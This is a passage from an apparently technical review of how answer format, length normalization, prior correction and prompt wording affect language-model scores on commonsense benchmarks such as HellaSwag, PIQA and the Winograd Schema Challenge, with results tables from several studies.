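| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.1 | 72.7 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.3 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.2 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 84.3 |
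| Mistral Small 24B | 25.2 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.5 |

Every reported score is within about a point of the prediction. The gains also shrink or disappear where the trick should not work. The tuned Mistral Small scores 86.3% on HellaSwag in the symbol format, so it cannot be repeating one letter, and it gains only 0.9 points. The tuned Mistral 7B, which scores 53.5%, loses 2.3 points.

A second version of the classifier learned from human judgments about which format fits a question's wording. Those labels don't depend on the position of the answer. This version lowered average accuracy on eight of nine benchmarks and made no real difference on the ninth, Social IQa. Lee and colleagues had kept Social IQa out of the training data as a check, and the version trained on labels from the models raised accuracy there by only 0.07 points on average.

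The gains would be doubtful even if "the index of the answer" means something else. The DeBERTaV3 classifier was trained on almost 32,000 HellaSwag items, and for a model that keeps answering "A", the label "symbol" effectively marks the first option as correct. The classifier could therefore have learned to answer the questions itself. Lee and colleagues found that labels from three models also worked for others, and took this as a sign of shared preferences. However, a shared habit of answering "A" would have the same effect. Removing the index and shuffling the options would test whether any of the gain is real. This problem does not affect the averages for the two formats, which do not involve the classifier.

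### When the model writes its answer

In the generation format, the model also sees the options but can reason before it answers. *Global PIQA* provides each item in a cloze format for base models and a generation format for tuned ones. It recommends generation for most purposes, because the cloze format can be difficult for base models without examples.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty depends on the item. On the English PIQA, ten examples raise the average cloze score only from 78.0% to 78.9%, but examples matter a great deal on CommonsenseQA, where the prompt is a question. In *Global PIQA*, the items written separately for each language include unfinished sentences and goals as well as questions, while those translated across languages are all questions. Its cloze format attaches each candidate answer directly to the prompt, so it probably underrates base models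 more on the translated items.

Using one format for base models and another for tuned ones makes the two groups hard to compare. Any difference could come from the tuning, from seeing the options or from the chance to reason. The paired models of Lee and colleagues give an idea of the size of the problem, with the symbol format standing in for generation. These are PIQA scores with ten examples:

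| Model | Base, cloze | Tuned, cloze | Base, symbol | Tuned, symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 82.5 | 80.4 | 90.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.3 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 59.9 |

Tuning seems to add 5.4 points to Qwen3's score when the base model is tested in the cloze format and the tuned model in the symbol format. When both are tested in the same format, the tuned model scores about 2 points lower. For the small Llama, tuning seems to lower the score by 16 points in the same cross-format comparison, but the tuned model scores 9 points higher than the base model in the symbol format, and the two differ by less than 2 points in the cloze format.

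Testing every model in the generation format would not make the comparison neutral. Gu and colleagues found that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning raised MMLU scores for tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but tended to lower them slightly for base models. A base model may lose points in this format because it does not follow the instruction, even if it has the relevant knowledge.

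The main results in *Global PIQA* all use generation, so they do not mix formats, but conditions still differed between systems. The Claude and Gemini models could use up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning before they answered, and GPT-5.4 ran at its "medium" setting. *Global PIQA* shows these closed systems' scores as a reference line rather than comparing them directly with open-weight models.

To measure how tuning changes a model's everyday knowledge, a tester can score the untuned and tuned versions in the cloze format, or give both versions the lettered options and several examples. Either method requires the model's token probabilities. Companies that run closed systems rarely provide these for text the tester chooses, so testers of those systems can usually use only the generation format.

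## How much do length, wording and the order of options matter?

In the cloze format, every further token tends to lower an answer's log-probability, so a long correct answer can lose to a short wrong one. Testers usually compensate by dividing the log-probability by the answer's length. The result can depend on the unit of length, as in this invented example:

| Answer | Log-probability | Tokens | Characters | Per token | Per character |
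|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −12 | 4 | 20 | −3.00 | −0.600 |
| Long | −15 | 6 | 24 | −2.50 | −0.625 |

The short answer has the higher raw score, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing the score by the number of tokens puts the long answer ahead, but dividing by the number of characters puts the short one ahead again. The long answer does better per token because its tokens are shorter, as happens when the tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces. The later pieces barely lower the sum, but each adds one to the token count.

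The developers of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, prefer to measure length in characters because token counts depend on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues consider this irrelevant because a tester ranks a question's options using one model and one tokenizer. The tokenizer still matters somewhat when a tester compares two models, because each tokenizer splits different words and so favors different answers.

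Dividing by bytes instead of characters rarely changes the ranking of the options. In the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the two counts match in plain English. Most Chinese and Hindi characters take three bytes, so dividing by bytes shrinks the scores of all the options by roughly the same factor.

Dividing by length can also overcorrect. Later tokens are easier to predict because they have more context, so long answers tend to have better averages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.2 1B gets 72% of HellaSwag items right when the correct ending is the longest and 59% when it is not. Its overall accuracy of 62% implies that the correct ending is the longest in about a quarter of the items, as expected by chance. The bias therefore affects which items the model gets right but probably doesn't inflate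 its total score.

### Correcting for rare wording

Two answers of the same length can still differ in how common their wording is. One CommonsenseQA question reads "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model would be more likely to write "bathtub", which is not among the options. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that all the possible wordings share a fixed amount of probability. Probability assigned to "bathtub" therefore reduces what is left for "whirlpool bath", and a wrong option such as "puddle" may score higher.

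Their remedy, prior correction, subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question:

$$\log p(y \mid c) - \log p(y \mid u),$$

where $u$ is a neutral prompt. Suppose "puddle" scores −4 after the question and −3 after the neutral prompt, while "whirlpool bath" scores −6 and −9. The raw scores favor "puddle", but the corrected scores are −1 for "puddle" and +3 for "whirlpool bath". The question has made "whirlpool bath" about 20 times as probable and "puddle" only about a third as probable.

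The choice of neutral prompt also matters. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates for an answer with no context varied widely, so they kept the end of the normal prompt, such as "the answer is:". Without solved examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored 66.7% on CommonsenseQA with prior correction, 61.0% with raw log-probabilities and 57.4% with division by the number of tokens. On HellaSwag, it scored highest with division by the number of tokens (77.2%), followed by raw log-probabilities (57.6%) and prior correction (53.5%).

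To test their explanation, they reversed the items of COPA, the cause-and-effect benchmark. In the normal version, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores the same words, "the bar closed", after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Because the scored words are the same for both options, the options' wordings don't compete for probability, and raw scoring and prior correction always choose the same answer.

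Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason raw scoring does worse, but their results are less clear. If competition was holding raw scoring back, reversing the items should help it, but it did so at only four of eight model sizes. For the largest GPT-3, reversing them lowered raw accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%, while prior correction reached 89.2% on the normal items. The reversed sentences read less naturally, which may have hidden a gain.

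They also suggest why dividing by the number of tokens works. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of similar frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer roughly indicates how improbable it is without the question. Length normalization would then crudely correct for the answer's prior probability.

### Which correction for which benchmark?

Gu and colleagues propose a testing standard, OLMES, that assigns a correction to each benchmark. The table shows the average cloze accuracy of the 15 base models they tested, with five examples in the prompt.

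| Benchmark | Raw | Per character | Per token | Prior correction | OLMES choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 61.2 | characters |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 64.1 | characters |
| Social IQa | 51.5 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 53.0 | characters |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 68.4 | prior correction |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 54.1 | prior correction |

OLMES also uses prior correction for ARC-Challenge, and divides scores by the number of characters for ARC-Easy and MMLU. It uses raw scores for WinoGrande because the model scores the same words after either name, so neither correction can change the ranking. *Dual-objective Language Models* follows these choices for both its left-to-right and masked scores.

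Gu and colleagues chose a scoring method for each benchmark based partly on results and partly on reasoning. They assigned prior correction to the benchmarks whose answers contain unexpected words. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, dividing each answer's score by its number of characters gave the best result for 7 of the 15 models, but they rejected this method because its advantage comes from "yes" having one more letter than "no".

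The choice of prior correction for CommonsenseQA is the least secure. The four models with the highest overall averages all did better on that benchmark with a different rule. A later version of OLMo 7B, for example, scored 71.6% raw, 70.4% with prior correction and only 59.0% per token. Strong models may learn from the five examples what kind of wording to expect, which would make the correction less useful. On OpenBookQA, by contrast, prior correction was best for every model.

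### One model at its best and worst settings

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured how far such choices can move a score. They studied DeepMind's Gopher, an autoregressive model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models with 44 million to 7.1 billion. Gopher was too slow for the many runs needed to compare settings, so they used the 7-billion-parameter model. They varied:

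- the scoring rule: raw, per token or prior correction;
- the prompt: with or without labels such as "[Question]", and for PIQA and Social IQa also with the question rewritten as a statement;
- the scored text: the answer alone, or the question and answer together.

| Benchmark | Best setting | Worst setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 50.8 | 19.7 |
| PIQA | 78.7 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
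| Social IQa | 48.5 | 43.9 | 4.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.0 | 59.7 | 2.3 |

The scoring rule mattered most overall, but rewriting questions as statements made the largest difference on Social IQa. The true ranges may be wider, because Hoffmann and colleagues changed one kind of setting at a time instead of trying every combination. The WinoGrande range looks too narrow, since the same model scores 64.6% in another table in the paper.

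A poor setting can also make a new method look better than it is. In an earlier study, GPT-2 scored 41.1% on Social IQa, and 47.5% with added statements from a commonsense knowledge model. Hoffmann and colleagues got 46.7% from GPT-2 by improving the settings, without any added knowledge.

### How much of a score needs the question?

Hoffmann and colleagues also removed the question and had each model choose between the answers. If the answers contained no clues about which was correct, accuracy would fall to the level of guessing. The table shows Gopher's results without solved examples. The last column shows the share of Gopher's gain over guessing that remains without the question.

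| Benchmark | Guessing | Answers only | With the question | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 59% |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 76% |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 18% |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 4% |

On PIQA, Gopher keeps three quarters of its gain over guessing when it isn't given the goal. On WinoGrande, almost all of its gain over guessing depends on having the rest of the sentence. Always choosing the longest option did about as well as guessing, so length does not reveal the right answers.

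Larger models also keep much of their improvement when they aren't shown the question. From the smallest model to Gopher, accuracy on HellaSwag rises by 51 points with the opening and by 31 points without it. A higher HellaSwag score therefore partly reflects a better ability to tell natural from unnatural text.

Chizhov and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. Qwen 2.5 32B scores 84% on HellaSwag in the cloze format and 62% when they remove the opening. When it sees all four endings and writes the number of its choice, it scores 92% with the opening and 70% without. Across their models, about 68% of predictions stayed the same without the opening, but some of those were wrong, including more than half for the small Pythia 1B. It is more telling that all ten models they compared correctly answered the same 18% of the questions without the opening, because ten models guessing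 independently would almost never all be right.

They blame the machine-written wrong endings. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to inspect all 10,042 items, and it flagged language errors in 24.1% of the correct endings and 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. Each set contains three endings, so if errors occur independently, about 32% of individual wrong endings have one, which is closer to the rate for correct endings. Nonsense is probably a better clue than language errors to which endings are wrong. Gemini flagged utterly implausible text among the wrong endings of 85.1% of the items, including advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats, but flagged only 3.2% of the correct endings as illogical.

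PIQA may be different, because a model that sees only the answers can still use common sense to score above chance. For example, when the goal is to make a pillow, one answer is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. A model that rejects this answer without seeing the goal has still used some knowledge of tin cans.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend either reporting the gap between the full score and the answer-only score or using prior correction, which subtracts each answer's own probability. Both methods remove credit for spotting bad text, but they may also remove credit for knowledge. Prior correction lowers the average PIQA score of Gu and colleagues' models by 13.5 points compared with dividing by the number of characters, and some of the lost points probably reflect real knowledge of objects.

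### Small changes to the prompt

Sensible rewording often has little effect. Gu and colleagues changed "A." to "A)", added an empty line, replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer", and swapped three of the five solved examples. They tested these changes separately and together on five models and three benchmarks, and the average over all versions was never more than 1.4 points from the original score. On PIQA, Llama 3 8B scored between 80.7% and 82.8%, a range that sampling error on 1,000 questions could largely explain.

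A model may score higher on a benchmark's original questions than on paraphrases because it saw the original wording in training. If so, the effect should be stronger for older benchmarks, which have had more time to end up in training text. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports results for 34 models on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks. More models tended to score higher on the original wording of older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant.

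The order of the options cannot matter in the cloze format, because the model scores each answer separately. In the symbol format, some models favor a particular letter. Suppose a model answers "A" on 20% of four-option questions regardless of their content and gets 80% of the others right. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, the model scores 69%. It scores 84% if the correct answer is always A and 64% if the correct answer is never A.

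Benchmarks usually spread the correct answers fairly evenly across the answer letters, so a preference for one letter adds errors without inflating the score. Gu and colleagues considered rotating each question's options through all positions, but decided that the small gain in reliability wasn't worth the extra computation. They rely instead on the cloze score, which is normally higher than the multiple-choice score for a model with a strong letter preference.

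### A weakness of the models or of the scoring?

Researchers disagree about why scores change with wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat this sensitivity as a weakness of the models. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly on science, logic and general knowledge, in ways that should not change the correct answer. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. "Padding" means adding characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

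| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases, though a swap between two models with nearly equal scores may count as a changed ranking.

They also measured how often individual answers switch between right and wrong across versions of a question. If a model gets a question right in a share $q$ of its versions, the question contributes $q(1-q)$ to the variation caused by the prompt. This is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and 0.25 when it is right half the time. For some models, the prompt causes up to half of all the variation in correctness. A model with 80% accuracy would reach half if it were right half the time on about a third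 of the questions and always right or always wrong on the rest. The estimate is an upper limit, because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from randomness in the model's output.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring method causes most of the apparent sensitivity. They gave seven tuned models the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in their instructions, option labels and requested form of reply. For example, one template asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option". A tester who compares the probabilities of bare letters at the start of the reply is comparing replies that the model was told not to give.

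On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when its answers were scored by comparing the options' likelihoods. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the model wrote a reply and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct answer. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. Three human annotators checked a sample of the replies and almost always agreed with the judge on the multiple-choice questions.

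Strict scoring can be stable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues scored answers with a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and the resulting rankings were as consistent as the judge's.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing, the change closest to Hua and colleagues' templates, lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by at most 1.2 points. The large losses came from typos, spacing and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test. Some of the loss from padding may be due to scoring, because Romanou and colleagues asked for a letter and a model can lose points by replying in another form. The loss from typos is harder to attribute to scoring, since even Claude Opus 4.5, which did well with padding and paraphrasing, lost over 6 points.

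Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change, as long as about as many become wrong as become right. In the sample that people checked, Gemma 2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 80% of the OpenBookQA questions. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but on the remaining 20% the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. A tester who only wants a benchmark average can ignore these changes, but they matter to anyone who depends on individual answers.

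Using a language model as a judge can add further instability. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), five paraphrases of a prompt led to different rankings of four models on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. The rankings used only 100 answers per task, so models with similar scores could easily switch ranks. Judging free-form answers is also harder than recognizing which of four options a model has picked, so the result is only weak evidence against Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice scores.

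Their remedy is of limited use for base models, which often don't answer in a form that a judge could mark. For these models, testers can average over several prompts. For each task in *FIN-bench-v2*, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) provide five handwritten Finnish wordings in the cloze format and five in the symbol format. To choose reliable tasks, they trained small base models and checked whether the scores near the end of training were at least three standard deviations above guessing. They used the median result over the five wordings so that a task's selection did not depend on a single prompt. Finnish versions of ARC-Challenge and GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, met their criteria, but MMLU did not.

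## Can a change of format look like progress in reasoning?

In 2019, the best score on the Winograd Schema Challenge in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from BERT's 64%, no better than guessing, to RoBERTa's 89%. RoBERTa was pre-trained on far more text than BERT, but its developers also changed the format of the questions, so the gain may not have come from pre-training alone. Both models were fine-tuned on labeled examples before the test, and when a model is fine-tuned, the format affects how well it learns the task as well as how it answers.

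### How Winograd scores rose

Kocijan and colleagues collected these results in their 2022 history of the challenge. The tests differ, so the rows are not a strict ranking.

| Year | System | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in a contest | 60 pronoun problems from existing texts | 58% |
| 2018 | Several small language models combined | 273 Winograd sentences | 63.7% |
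| 2019 | GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 273 Winograd sentences | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | 273 Winograd sentences | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE questions | 89.0% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 273 Winograd sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 273 Winograd sentences | 88.3% |

The SuperGLUE questions first appeared in an older collection, GLUE, as WNLI. In a WNLI item, the model reads a sentence, such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and must decide whether it follows that the demonstrators feared violence. Answering "no" every time scores 65.1%, and by early 2019 no model had done better. This is partly because the validation items are slightly altered training items with the opposite answers, so a model that memorizes its training sentences gets them wrong. *Efficient Distributed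 Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) calls it standard to leave WNLI out of GLUE results for this reason.

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, turned the WNLI items back into pronoun problems. They masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the nouns in the sentence. BERT scored 65.8% without fine-tuning, 71.9% after training on about 1,300 similar problems, and 74.7% when the training also included 2.4 million sentences made from Wikipedia.

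*RoBERTa* (2019) adopted this approach after finding the original format hard to work with. The researchers used a program to find other noun phrases in each sentence and trained the model to rank the correct phrase above them. They made a similar change to another GLUE task, but warned that the result was "not directly comparable to BERT" and also reported a score in the original format. They didn't report an original-format score for WNLI.

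### From yes or no to a choice

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, asked how much of the rise came from task formalization, meaning the combination of input format, loss function and reused pre-trained parts. They broke the change from BERT's format to RoBERTa's into steps, using sentences such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset":

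1. Mark the pronoun and one noun phrase, here "Jim". A new layer reads the model's internal states for both, along with the classification marker, and answers yes or no. This is SuperGLUE's own baseline.
2. Write "Jim" in place of "he" and have the new layer judge the whole sentence, still with yes or no.
3. Keep the training the same, but at test time score the sentence with "Kevin" as well. Answer yes only if "Jim" scores higher.
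4. Train on the sentences for all the candidates, not only the one in question.
5. Make the candidates compete during training, by turning their scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
6. Mask the pronoun and drop the new layer. The pre-trained masking head, the part of the network that learned to fill in masks, now supplies the probability of each candidate.

Steps 1 to 3 train the model with a yes-or-no loss,

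$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $p$ is the model's probability that the phrase is correct and $y$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Step 6 uses

$$-\log \frac{P(c^{*} \mid s)}{\sum_j P(c_j \mid s)},$$

where $s$ is the sentence with the masked pronoun, $c^{*}$ the correct candidate and $c_j$ each candidate in turn.

A model can get a yes-or-no question wrong but answer correctly when it chooses between two options. Suppose it gives "Jim" a probability of 0.4 and "Kevin" 0.1. If each name is judged separately against a threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly rejects Jim. If it only has to pick the likelier name, it correctly picks Jim, even though its knowledge of yelling is the same in both cases.

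Liu and colleagues ran each format 60 times with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and random seeds. They did this for RoBERTa and BERT on the SuperGLUE questions (554 for training, 104 for validation) and for RoBERTa on WinoGrande with a medium-sized training set, for a total of 1,080 runs. The table shows the validation accuracy that the best quarter of runs reached or exceeded.

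| Format | RoBERTa, SuperGLUE | BERT, SuperGLUE | RoBERTa, WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner answer | 63.5 | 63.5 | 50.4 |
| 1. Yes or no, marked phrase | 65.4 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| 2. Yes or no, whole sentence | 63.5 | 67.3 | 50.4 |
| 3. Choice at test time | 67.3 | 72.1 | 53.0 |
| 4. Training on all candidates | 78.1 | 70.2 | 53.9 |
| 5. Competing candidates | 82.0 | 68.3 | 53.1 |
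| 6. Pre-trained masking head | 86.5 | 76.9 | 67.5 |

RoBERTa's score on the SuperGLUE questions rises 21.1 points from the first format to the last, and BERT's rises 10.6. Liu and colleagues attribute 2 to 6 points to multiple choice by itself, which matches the difference between formats 1 and 3 (1.9 points for RoBERTa and 5.8 for BERT). RoBERTa's largest gain from a single change comes from training on all the candidates, which doesn't improve BERT's score.

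The rise from 64% to 89% can't be neatly divided between pre-training and format, because the benefit of better pre-training appears in only one of the two formats. Although RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text than BERT, it scores about a point lower in the yes-or-no format. With the masking head, it scores 9.6 points higher.

### Typical runs and best runs

For most of the formats, RoBERTa's scores on the SuperGLUE questions depended heavily on the settings and the random seed. Across all the formats, its scores ranged from chance level to about the best published. The standard deviation was 7 points with competing candidates and a new layer, but 2 points with the masking head. BERT's scores were not as stable with its own masking head.

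Liu and colleagues also combined RoBERTa's five best runs in each format and scored them on SuperGLUE's 146 test questions. The combined models scored 80% with the old marked-phrase format and 86% with the masking head, a difference of about nine questions. So RoBERTa could do well in the old format, though a typical run didn't. On this evidence, only 6 of the 22 points between BERT's published 64% and RoBERTa's 86% come from the format. The other 16 come from some combination of better pre-training, a search over 60 runs and the pooling of five models.

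BERT's pre-training didn't prevent a high score on WNLI either. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) lists a BERT-based system that also scored 89.0%. The system combined the masked-pronoun method with a measure of similarity between the pronoun and each candidate, and it pooled several models.

The same gap between typical and best runs appears on WinoGrande. With competing candidates and a new layer, three quarters of Liu and colleagues' runs scored 53.1% or less, while the WinoGrande paper had reported 68% with the same format and training set size. Scores for the first and last formats differ by only 1.6 points on WinoGrande, so the masking head's large gain on the SuperGLUE questions does not extend to every dataset.

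### Questions rewritten as ordinary text

In *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) tested the masking head on other commonsense benchmarks. A standard classifier for COPA, the cause-and-effect benchmark, receives two separate sentences, such as "The man broke his toe" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". The researchers joined the two with "because": "The man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot." For CommonsenseQA, they put "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer. For HellaSwag and its predecessor SWAG, they attached each ending to its opening.

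They then used the pseudo-log-likelihood in an unusual way, masking the words of the question instead of those of the answer:

$$S_i = \sum_{k} \log P\big(p_k \mid p_{\setminus k},\, h_i\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th token of the question, $p_{\setminus k}$ the rest of the question, and $h_i$ the candidate answer. If the hammer makes "toe" easier to recover than a hole in a sock does, the hammer wins. As in the reversed COPA items of Holtzman and colleagues, the scored words are the same for every candidate. They also tried masking up to five neighboring tokens together and adding up the scores.

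The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy without any fine-tuning.

| Scored words | COPA | CommonsenseQA | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Answer, with the question removed | 54.6 | 22.0 | 60.6 | 50.8 |
| Answer | 69.8 | 37.4 | 72.5 | 58.8 |
| Question, one mask | 74.0 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 37.1 |
| Question, up to four masks | 80.0 | 56.1 | – | – |

The 80.0% on COPA is well above the 70.6% that a BERT classifier reached after fine-tuning, though RoBERTa's better pre-training accounts for some of the difference. When Tamborrino and colleagues made the sentences illogical by swapping "because" and "so", accuracy fell to 64.4%. The score therefore depends on the causal link and not just on related words such as "toe" and "foot".

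On HellaSwag, RoBERTa scores only 8 points higher with the opening and endings than with the endings alone. Tamborrino and colleagues left SWAG and HellaSwag out of their fine-tuning experiments because the endings reveal so much about the correct answer.

For COPA and CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa was fine-tuned 20 times in each of three ways: with the masking head, with a standard classifier, and with a new layer that received the joined text. On COPA, which has only 400 training items, the masking head scored 92.4%, about 5 points above the standard classifier and 3 above the new layer, so over half of the gain over the standard classifier came from reusing the head. The standard deviation across runs was 1.35 points with the masking head and 12.8 with the standard classifier.

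With all 9,741 CommonsenseQA training questions, the masking head led by only 76.4% to 75.4%, a difference of about six questions. On the private test set, it scored 71.6%, slightly below the 72.1% of a RoBERTa classifier whose developers had searched widely for good settings. With 1% of the training questions, the masking head led by 56.7% to 40.2%.

### Inflated scores or hidden ability?

Liu and colleagues regard the gain from adding candidates as irrelevant to the test's purpose, because a program that finds nouns improves the score without improving the model's reasoning. They want benchmark creators to either supply the candidates or forbid their use. But the original Winograd questions supplied candidates, such as the trophy and the suitcase. SuperGLUE's yes-or-no version departs from that design, and RoBERTa's developers partly restored that design.

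The CommonsenseQA results are good evidence that a standard classifier can understate a model's ability. The classifier scored 40.2% after training on about 97 questions, while the same pre-trained weights scored 47.8% with one mask and no fine-tuning. Since the higher score used no labeled examples and the answers alone contain few clues, RoBERTa's weights must already have held information that the classifier's new layer had not learned to use.

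If a new layer does worse mainly because it starts untrained, enough training data should remove the disadvantage. In *Does the Objective Matter?*, Yordanov, Camburu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 41,000 WinoGrande examples in four formats, all of which compare two candidates. Among runs that learned the task, average accuracy on WinoGrande was 78.2% for a new layer that compares whole sentences and 76.3% for the masking head. On the 273 Winograd sentences, all four formats scored between 89.0% and 90.2%. Training still often failed during the search for good settings, where only 49 of 96 runs with the new layer and 54 of 96 with the masking head learned the task.

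A choice between two candidates doesn't guarantee a good score. If the format produced high scores by itself, it should also raise the scores of weak models. In *It's All in the Heads*, Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021) gave multilingual BERT Winograd problems in six languages, always with exactly two candidates. They fine-tuned it in one language with the masked-pronoun method and tested it in the others, where it averaged 51 to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a harder test than SuperGLUE's, because the model has to carry a skill over to a new language.

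The masking head could still be better at exploiting accidental clues. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, checked for this by deleting both candidates from the text, which leaves fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". They gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a Winograd pair right, so guessing scores 25%. These are their results on the Winograd pairs for RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande:

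| Format | Full sentences | Candidates deleted |
|---|---|---|
| New layer | 79.4 | 40.4 |
| Pre-trained masking head | 80.9 | 29.8 |

The masking head scores slightly higher than the new layer on the real sentences and closer to chance on the fragments. The new layer therefore relies more on whatever clues the fragments contain.

### Did fine-tuning teach the reasoning?

Elazar and colleagues argue that models learn most of their apparent reasoning from the labeled examples rather than from pre-training. To test models without fine-tuning, they replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and masked the word that differs between the two sentences. For "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___", the model has to assign a higher probability to "large" than to "small". On WinoGrande, RoBERTa got 54.9% of the sentences right, but it got both sentences right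 in only 12.5% of the pairs. Because the pair score is below the 25% expected from guessing, they describe the models' performance as random.

The figures don't quite support that. They correspond to 144 pairs of sentences. RoBERTa got both sentences right in 18 pairs, one right in 122, and both wrong in 4. A model that guessed would get both right about as often as both wrong. In most pairs RoBERTa chose the same word twice, probably because it found that word more likely regardless of the noun. In the 22 pairs where it changed its answer, it got both sentences right 18 times. RoBERTa seems to have some knowledge, but it is weak and easily outweighed by word frequency.

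In Elazar and colleagues' learning curves, which average three runs at each training size, RoBERTa solved 35.6% of WinoGrande pairs with the masking head and 16.3% with a new layer after training on 1,000 examples. With 16,000 examples, the new layer led by 53.1% to 41.7%. This suggests that the masking head made better use of what RoBERTa already knew, while the new layer gained more from additional examples. BERT, however, did worse with the masking head at nearly every training size. The researchers used the same settings throughout, so some of these differences may reflect poor tuning.

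The content of the training examples affects scores, as does their number. Paired examples show a model which small change to a sentence reverses the answer. When Kocijan and colleagues halved their training set in 2019, BERT scored 70.3% on the Winograd sentences if the remaining examples came in pairs and 66.3% if they included only one sentence from each pair.

The experiments suggest that when training data are scarce, most of the format effect comes from some formats hiding ability the model already has, although fine-tuning clearly adds something too. A more direct test would run Liu and colleagues' six formats on newly written pairs, with several training set sizes and a control that deletes the candidates. If the yes-or-no formats caught up as the training set grew, they had been hiding ability. The choice formats would be inflating the score if they kept their lead and also scored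 well with the candidates deleted. Elazar and colleagues ran this control only for formats that offer a choice.

Researchers continued to format benchmarks differently after the debate. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning without Introducing New Latency* (2023) uses the masking head for its Winograd task and a new classifier for each of its other five tasks. Its Winograd and COPA scores for the same method therefore come from tasks that differ in format as well as subject.

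### What the Winograd score measured

A model's ability to resolve pronouns can be real even if the model lacks common sense. In their 2022 history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the people who built it, say it was a mistake to assume that resolving these pronouns requires commonsense knowledge. People may use what they know about luggage to decide what "it" means, but a program can resolve the pronoun without that knowledge. They write that the challenge succeeded in being easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning.

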